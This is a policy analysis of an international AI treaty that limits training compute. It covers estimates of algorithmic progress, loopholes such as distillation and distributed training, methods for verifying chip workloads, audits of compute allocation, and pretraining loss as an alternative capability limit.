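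Part of the draft's original buffer is probably already gone, because Scher and colleagues based their numbers on the methods of mid-2025. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 matches one of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is about what DeepSeek used for R1. If it improves 10-fold a year, the same run matches one of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A government that took up the draft today would need to choose the numbers again.

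### Why the estimates of progress differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates, including those by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The highest estimate in common use comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in required compute |
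|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold (range 1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold (range 2 to 40) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold by the main method (range 2 to 50) |
| Scher, 2025 | The least compute needed to match an existing benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages |
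| Personal best guess of the writer of the Epoch AI post | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 3-fold estimate from 2024 leaves out all gains from post-training, including the reasoning models that now lead the field. Scher's data include many of those gains, as well as gains from distillation.

Scher also measures catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Other researchers study how much the frontier advances because of better methods. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from a stronger model's answers and already know that the goal is reachable. For a treaty, catch-up is the relevant rate for estimating how soon a small hidden cluster could reproduce what large ones did before the ban. Frontier progress matters more for estimating how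 soon anyone could surpass the best existing models.

For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and draws a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median across scores is 16-fold, and an average using weights Scher chose is about 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. Scher's own best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

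Some of the lines rest on only two or three models, and one implies a fall of 30,000-fold a year. A commenter objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, accounted for the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Newer models may do well on benchmarks because developers trained them for the tests, and the method doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models use when answering.

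A comparison of two Qwen models from the same company supports a fast rate of improvement in training efficiency. The smaller model was released about seven and a half months after the larger one and performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which amounts to a gain of about 40-fold a year. But this is only one pair, and Scher picked models that were near the frontier of efficiency.

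Scher forecast that the training compute needed to reach the same benchmark score would fall about 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the commenter forecast about 13-fold. They disagreed far more about the method than about the conclusion that 3-fold is too low an estimate for catch-up.

Other evidence points to slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold by Gundlach and colleagues. The estimate is based on falling prices for running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is indirect evidence about the cost of training.

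The Epoch post also suggests that much of the progress measured in all these studies may come from better data. If so, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but ignored data would miss a main source of improvement. The MIRI draft avoids this by also covering data curation and data generation.

Another part of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that help mainly at large scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds for larger models, a ban on large training runs would itself slow measured progress, and small clusters would gain less than estimated in the drift table. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit, so a treaty shouldn't depend on the pattern holding.

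The evidence makes 10-fold a year a more sensible planning figure than 3-fold, mainly because the 3-fold estimates leave out some or all of the gain from post-training. But the high estimate and the draft treaty both come from MIRI, and the 10-fold guess in the Epoch post isn't independent of them, because the post's writer drew partly on Scher's work. A drafter should also test the treaty against 60-fold, because a limit that fails within a year at that rate needs a way to change quickly. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold at once in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

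### Gains that the count leaves out

Even an accurate count of training compute can mislead about a model's capabilities, for example when the model was distilled from a larger one. The Epoch post gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of that model's training compute. The EU's rules would count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but the MIRI draft seems to leave it out, because it defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights.

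A treaty would weaken distillation over time because nobody could lawfully train a stronger model to copy from. But existing models would remain available to distill from, so weaker models could continue for years to catch up to the frontier as it stood at signing.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Heim and Koessler report that it usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, while post-training improvements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the total because developers do it repeatedly and regulators would have to measure each version. That is reasonable when the threshold is a filter, since testers can examine the improved model later, but a ban includes no later test that would detect the added capability.

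The draft's separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training addresses this only in part. If fine-tuning takes 1 percent of the original compute, the cap permits it for any model trained with up to 10²⁵ FLOP. A run just below the reporting line would take 16 H100s about 18 days, and nobody would have to approve it. Drafters also need to state whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together, because otherwise a developer could split a forbidden run into several permitted ones.

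A count of training compute also misses the effect of longer inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that longer inference could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. The gain has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute. Adding inference compute to the total isn't a simple fix, because whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend on how people use it as well as on how its developer made it.

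*Beyond Training* notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one counts inference. The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models so that people can keep using them. Barnett sees some protection here because very heavy inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

Distributed training could get around the limit even if training doesn't become more efficient. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, so 60 clusters of 16 H100s could finish it in a month if they lost no efficiency by working together. The chips would cost around $30 million. The draft forbids this because it treats chips networked to work on the same task as one cluster, but each site would look permitted when viewed on its own.

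Barnett suggests several responses. A treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the number of chips allowed in them. Internet providers could look for the data traffic that such a run produces, although a capable state might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for the operation directly. Each of these measures makes verification more intrusive or less certain, which removes some of the simplicity that made compute attractive to regulate.

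### Restricting research to protect the number

The obvious way to deal with drift is to lower the limits each year. With 3-fold annual progress, the allowance of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try.

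They therefore propose to slow the drift by restricting the research that causes it. The restrictions in their draft cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An office of the technical body would sort this work into banned research and controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

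Barnett thinks governments would need such a restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. One reason is that algorithmic progress comes in jumps as well as small steps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. If a treaty body lowered its limits on a fixed schedule, a single jump like this could leave them too high. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas a state can repair a broken monitoring system.

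The treaty limits compute because inspectors can count it, but to keep that limit meaningful it must also limit ideas, which brings back the trade-off between verifiability and risk relevance. Inspectors can't count ideas, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organizations. It would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

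These methods are most likely to work where the research depends on a small number of people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and believe that a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A government would struggle to move many of them into a secret program unnoticed. Wider definitions include far more people, such as the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences or the tens of millions with basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a search for an entirely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

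Interviews are also a weak check on a government that runs the forbidden research itself. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but someone in a secret state program is unlikely to speak freely under that state's oversight. A state could also refuse outsiders access to its classified research, just as it might refuse them access to a military data center.

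The draft provides for inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours. That helps detect a hall full of chips but gives researchers plenty of time to remove a few laptops. These inspections also require consensus in a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence services to monitor the other.

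Inspectors can look for signs of forbidden research when they review the code for a run above 10²² FLOP, since an unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has done such work. Tests of the resulting models would also show whether capability at a given level of compute is rising, which would give the technical body grounds to lower the limits. Both checks depend on the violator submitting a run for approval, so neither would detect a state that kept its discovery for a hidden cluster or saved it until it left the treaty.

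It is also unclear where forbidden research begins. The draft covers work that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and experts could disagree in good faith about which work that includes. The office can revise its categories, but each revision would give the parties something new to dispute. A FLOP limit can be an inaccurate measure of danger, but two governments can at least agree on whether a measured run exceeded it.

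Interviews and employment records also work only if people do the research. AI companies are trying to build systems that can automate it, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once such systems exist. A state could then look for better training methods by running a permitted model on permitted chips. To detect that, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing.

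## Checking what the chips are used for

Workload verification means checking what a set of chips has computed, not just that the chips exist. This is difficult because training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic, so an inspector who sees only that a chip is busy can't tell which it is doing. Inspectors could usually tell by reading the code, but few governments would let a rival do that, so most research in the field is on ways to establish what the chips did without exposing the code.

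### Accounting for every chip-hour

The main method, compute accounting, resembles an audit of a company's books. A data center's operator logs every job its chips run, and the verifier checks a sample of the entries. The verifier then adds up the chip-hours used by the logged jobs. The operator passes if the chips' remaining hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The log of a training run has to contain everything needed to repeat the run. Scher and Thiergart list the data, the settings, the random seed and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that the developer saves during training. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first checkpoint on separate machines and repeats the training. If the result matches the second checkpoint, that part of the log is probably true. Because the verifier repeats only small segments, it needs far fewer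 chips than the operator. The separate machines are in a data center that both sides trust not to leak information, and ideally the data center releases only a yes or no answer.

Customer requests are harder to repeat because the same model can give slightly different output on the same input, and because the operator has to store users' data until the check. Baker and colleagues outline ways to handle both problems.

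The final subtraction is also complicated because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. An operator might log a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ could be repetition or a hidden workload. Baker and colleagues would estimate the true total from power meters and similar sensors, but this first requires working out how much power an efficient version of each job should use, which they list as an unsolved problem.

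The smaller the forbidden run, the more accurate the accounts must be. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.08 percent of the computation that a facility with 100,000 H100s does in a year. If the operator logged that run as customer service, a verifier would have to re-run about 3,800 random entries of equal size for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, which a machine could do. Unexplained hours are a bigger problem, because if the verifier can't account for 1 percent of the facility's year, a dozen such runs could fit in that time.

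Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit. Compute accounting therefore suits a treaty with a high limit much better than it suits the MIRI draft.

The verifier needs more than a truthful log. Baker and colleagues list four claims to check: the declared work happened as described, it obeyed the rules, the known data centers did nothing else on a large scale, and no large hidden cluster exists. A government that wants to cheat will do so where checking is weakest, so good accounting at declared sites achieves little if the chip registry is incomplete.

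Developers can also split a large job into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could probably detect this. Their approach relies on the provider to watch its customers, but under a treaty the provider may be working for a government that is cheating.

### Limiting the flow of data between chips

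A verifier can skip much of the accounting if the chips are physically unable to take part in a large training run. Such a run usually spreads the data over many groups of chips. After each step, the groups exchange corrections to the model's weights, and a full set of corrections is about as large as the model. Groups that only answer customers' requests exchange little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside.

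They illustrate the difference with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights at 2 bytes each and took about 6.2 seconds per training step. A pod that answers customers reads up to about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token.

training: 405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

inference: 40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

The first figure is about 1.5 million times the second, but newer training methods remove most of that margin. Some let groups of chips exchange corrections about 100 times less often, and others compress the corrections about 100-fold. If a developer could get the full benefit of both, training would need only about 13 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart's example limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still slow training roughly 100-fold.

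That limit is already close to what inference needs, so a treaty body could not lower it much if training methods improved another tenfold. Compressing the text would help, and Scher and Thiergart think it could shrink a token from 17 bits to less than one.

Over such a slow connection, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video need more data than text and might not fit under the limit. The advantage is that inspectors would see no code. They would examine the cables and switches, install cameras and return at random times.

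A pod can still train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap on further training of an existing model, in about 23 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Developers can also use pods for part of reinforcement learning, because much of that work is inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the results. The data limit shows that a pod isn't part of a huge pretraining run, but not whether it is serving customers or producing material to improve the next model.

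### Devices attached to the chips

More detailed checks need equipment that monitors the chip while it runs. One design is a sealed box with a secure processor, which Scher and Thiergart also propose for proving a chip's location. Researchers call such devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the contents of the chip's memory with the log, or encrypt the chip's messages so that only approved chips can read them. A treaty body could update the processor's rules remotely as methods change, which would help with the problem that a fixed FLOP limit weakens over time.

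The same processor could stop a chip whose license had expired. The device would then be used for enforcement as well as inspection, and Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve stopping a chip. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had planted a weakness in the processor or the box.

A network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, can be separate from the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design from 2026, combines taps with a form of sealed record. The operator commits cryptographically to the evidence and keeps the readable version. The verifier later picks a random part, which the operator has to enter into a secure environment that produces a report in an agreed format. Since the operator has already committed, it can't rewrite the evidence after learning which part the verifier will check.

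The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring instead of digital parts that both sides must trust. Another version of the text, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. It aims for a system that is very likely to detect any evasion large enough to matter.

Power meters are simpler. In Scher and Thiergart's version, an inspector reads the code once while the chips run an approved job and records how their power use varies. After that, the inspector watches only the power readings and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart think that without the first code inspection, a state could disguise training as inference by accepting some loss of efficiency. The inspector would have to read the code again after every major software update, and nobody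 knows how stable the patterns are.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues arrange the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity and signs the record. | Some features are on the market, but a capable state could probably defeat them. |
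| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with the log. | Researchers have published designs but still have to solve how to analyze the traffic. |
| Sensors and re-running | Meters estimate the total work, and trusted machines repeat a sample of it. | Research stage: the trusted machines and tests for falsified jobs still need development. |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially. | Usable now, but the result depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
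| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. | Usable now, but practiced liars may pass. |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages. | Already in use, though a state may be unable to show others its evidence. |

Redundancy is valuable if the layers fail independently. If each of the six had an even chance of catching a violation, all of them would miss it one time in 64. But the first three are not yet dependable against a state, and without them the miss rate rises to one in eight. The real rate may be higher, because whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same insiders.

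In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected re-running to take one to five years to develop and devices attached to chips to take two to five. They thought states could introduce data-flow limits in under a year, using existing equipment. Two years later, the limits remain the most practical technical option, and most of the others are still research projects. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists and that enforcement of compute thresholds relies on companies' own reports. They think zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, are closer to practical use at frontier scale than other researchers believe.

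The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends creating hardware testbeds, holding prize competitions and building a fully verifiable data center, which suggests that the field has little ready to deploy. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 meeting on the subject, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Software-only methods are at an even earlier stage. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* warns that it is fairly likely to contain major errors.

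### What the verifier has to see

Any check that is more relevant to risk than counting chips also exposes more secrets. A chip registry shows a rival where the data centers are. The usage logs in Baker and colleagues' scheme contain model weights, training code, training data and users' conversations. A rival who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to develop it. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard this information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

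Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent AI chips, is meant to reduce how much verification exposes. Both sides inspect a test program in advance and supply their data encrypted. The chip runs only that program, then signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the verifier has little chance to extract anything else. Verifiers could use the same arrangement to test a model's abilities. The arrangement is secure only if neither side has tampered with the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the feature to be hackable.

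Physical access can often replace missing technology, which is Scher and Thiergart's most useful point for a drafter. States can let inspectors read the code if they lack secure devices, or allow cameras beside the network cables if they don't trust remote measurements. To limit leaks, inspectors could live at the site and have little contact with their home country. A treaty that had to start next year would be very intrusive, while one that started after several years of well-funded research might need much less access.

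A government that will accept neither intrusion nor delay can still turn its chips off. Inspectors can confirm the chips are off by checking the site's power supply, without learning any secrets, but the country loses the use of the chips.

### Sorting compute by purpose

Even with perfect logs, negotiators would still have to decide what a treaty should forbid. A cap on the size of training runs lets developers run thousands of smaller experiments to find better methods, which make the cap less effective. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable.

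In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any plan to slow AI needs verified records of how companies use their compute. Without them, a company could use unmonitored compute to evade a ban on large training runs, a delay before using new models or a monitoring requirement. Lifland also warns that delaying only training runs lets software improvements accumulate unused, which could cause a burst of progress later.

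*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the procedure. The company logs each job's chip-hours, user, chip type, the model or data involved, and whether the output feeds into training. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into categories. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor checks the report.

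Their example compares a company at full speed with one that has agreed to slow down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

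Under the proposal, the share of compute that advances capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and most of the freed compute goes to paying customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They are "not very confident in any given detail".

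This share is much more relevant to risk than a count of chips, and probably more relevant than a cap on single training runs, because it covers the experiments that produce algorithmic progress. It is also much harder to verify, since the auditor has to know why a job ran as well as what it was.

### The 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They think more auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent despite those incentives.

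Suppose this means 6 percent of all the company's compute. A declared capabilities share of 20 percent could then actually be 26 percent, which is still far below 66. The audit would establish that the company had made a deep cut, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a tight cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, considers leaving only 5 percent for capabilities research, and an error of 6 points could more than double that.

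A deeper problem with the estimate is that an error rate requires a correct answer to compare with, and the question of whether compute went to capabilities work may not have one. Chip-hours do, because a chip either ran for an hour or didn't. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also serves safety, but concede that it is "hard to give a crisp definition". Two honest auditors may disagree about whether an experiment on making models more reliable counts as capabilities work.

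Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute on the other side of it. But someone also has to judge whether that condition holds. In their example, the category for other research grows from 4 to 11 percent of compute once the cap applies, and the company benefits from classifying doubtful projects there. If a stricter auditor reclassified half of that category, the capabilities share would rise by 5.5 points, nearly the whole 6 percent. The effect on capability progress might be smaller. The August proposal assumes that safety research yields about a fifth as much capability progress as the same compute spent on capabilities directly. At that rate, the 11 percent would yield as much progress as about 2 percent of compute spent on capabilities.

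So the figure is plausible for chip-hours sorted under an agreed rulebook, but it can't settle how much of the compute really advances AI.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will match progress exactly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that matters, and they ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they exempt some safety research and product development so that this work can continue. They would drop the exemptions if auditors couldn't apply them.

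Rival states should probably start with the blunter rule and exempt only service to outside customers. They would argue less about motives, but the rule would also restrict useful safety research. Inspectors would still need to check how the exemption is used, because an outside customer could do research for the developer and send back the results.

### From companies to states

Dean and Larsen designed the scheme for companies that answer to a government. They want companies to be legally liable for their disclosures, for example by including them in financial reports. No court could impose similar penalties on a state. The August proposal says auditors inside the companies are enough for domestic rules, partly because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers. A government might tamper with its data centers or corrupt the supply of parts, and it could control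 the auditors.

The AI Futures Project therefore expects an international version to need more openness toward auditors and sturdier equipment, such as network taps. The United States and China would have to agree on who the auditors are and deal with chips outside the agreement. If they needed a pause before any of this was ready, each might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips. The categories would also have to be extended to cover a military or intelligence agency's own computing. They currently leave this out, and it is the use a government would be least willing to describe.

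The same 20 percent cap would also allow a country with five times as much compute as another to do five times as much capabilities research, and the weaker country may refuse to sign. The amount allowed also grows as a country adds chips. After a cut from 66 to 20 percent, a country whose total compute doubled every year would be back to its original amount of capabilities research in about 21 months. A treaty could prevent this by capping chip-hours instead of the share, but it would then need an accurate total for each country as well as an honest breakdown of how the compute is used.

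## Using text-prediction accuracy as a measure of capability

Compute limits restrict what developers put into training a model. A treaty could instead limit a property of the trained model, such as how well it predicts text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so a lower loss means better prediction. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

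The central idea of OpenAI's proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

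Pachocki's post describes an industry standard for companies, not states, and doesn't say who would judge compliance. OpenAI employees said soon afterwards that the post wasn't a specific proposal. A treaty that limited loss would therefore need rules and inspections that nobody at OpenAI has suggested.

### How to calculate the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each position, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next and takes its negative natural logarithm. The average over all N tokens is the loss:

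log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average, the loss, is about 0.77. A perfect predictor would give every token a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0. At a loss of 0.90, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token is 41 percent, and at 0.70 it is 50 percent.

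Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a program can store a text in fewer bits if it can guess most of what comes next. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training such a compressor on a vast amount of data, and that other methods make use of what the compressor has learned.

### Why loss is closer to capability than compute is

A compute limit weakens whenever somebody finds a way to get more out of each operation, but a loss limit doesn't weaken when the improvement is in pretraining. If cleaner data or a better design gives a developer a stronger model from the same number of FLOP, the loss falls and the developer reaches the limit with less compute.

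A FLOP count misses large gains in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less. The revoked American reporting threshold would not have covered them.

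Loss falls gradually during training, so a developer can measure it at each checkpoint and stop before crossing a limit, which tests of finished models don't allow.

The weakness of this measure is that nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki lists the measure's detachment from practical tests as one of its problems. There is little more evidence for a loss limit of 0.75 than for the MIRI draft's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP.

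### What OpenAI's figures show

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a breakpoint in February 2026.

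The rate of improvement matters when choosing a limit. Models would take about four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below the best current model's score at the earlier rate, but less than eight months at the later one.

The later rate is based on only a few models and may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the steep section is a one-time catch-up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once, with computing power it had not yet used. But 机器之心 reports a recent drop at Anthropic too, where an internal model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

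Mowshowitz reports two doubts about the data. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

The curve also doesn't match broader measures of capability on when progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The loss of OpenAI's models barely moved in that period. Mowshowitz points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

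In 2026 the reverse happened, and loss broke from its trend while the indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR has reviewed the hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the cause, a treaty body that tracked only loss would have had no warning of the acceleration in 2024.

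### Progress outside pretraining

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He includes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit: it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and it would push them toward riskier training.

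The evidence for the first drawback is that models with similar losses had different scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index. The table is based on the account of Kaplan's reply in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
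| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to 16 months of progress if that index has about the same scale as Epoch's, where the frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year.

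These cases show that post-training can outweigh pretraining, but not how often it does. Kaplan chose them from the period when developers were first teaching models to reason at length, a change that may have brought an unusually large gain. A rule also needs an estimate of how fast capability would keep rising after the loss stopped falling.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides one. Ivanov took the reasoning models that have an ECI score and a publicly available base model, which is the version before post-training. There were 19, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in how they divide text, and fitted the equation

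ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss, is 6.9 points (95 percent interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). The equation explains 90 percent of the variation in scores.

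Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Three years under a cap would then still add about 21 points, as much as the open-weight frontier gained in 19 months.

The true figure under a cap could be higher or lower, because no developer in the sample was subject to one. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move money and staff to post-training, which would then improve faster. On the other hand, some developers of open models distill them from stronger closed ones, and the effect attributed to release date includes the gain from doing so. If a treaty held back the closed models too, these developers would gain less from distillation.

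The sample is also small and covers only 18 months. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for the available machine. Using models from a single company changes the estimate considerably, though 52 percent stays within the margin of error. Ivanov doesn't know how likely the finding is to hold for closed models. The sample is still better evidence than Kaplan's pairs because it includes all but one of the models that met the criteria.

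Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pretraining would lose force as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's 2026 figures count against that. Pretraining and reasoning at the time of use are now both producing progress, and a loss limit restrains only pretraining.

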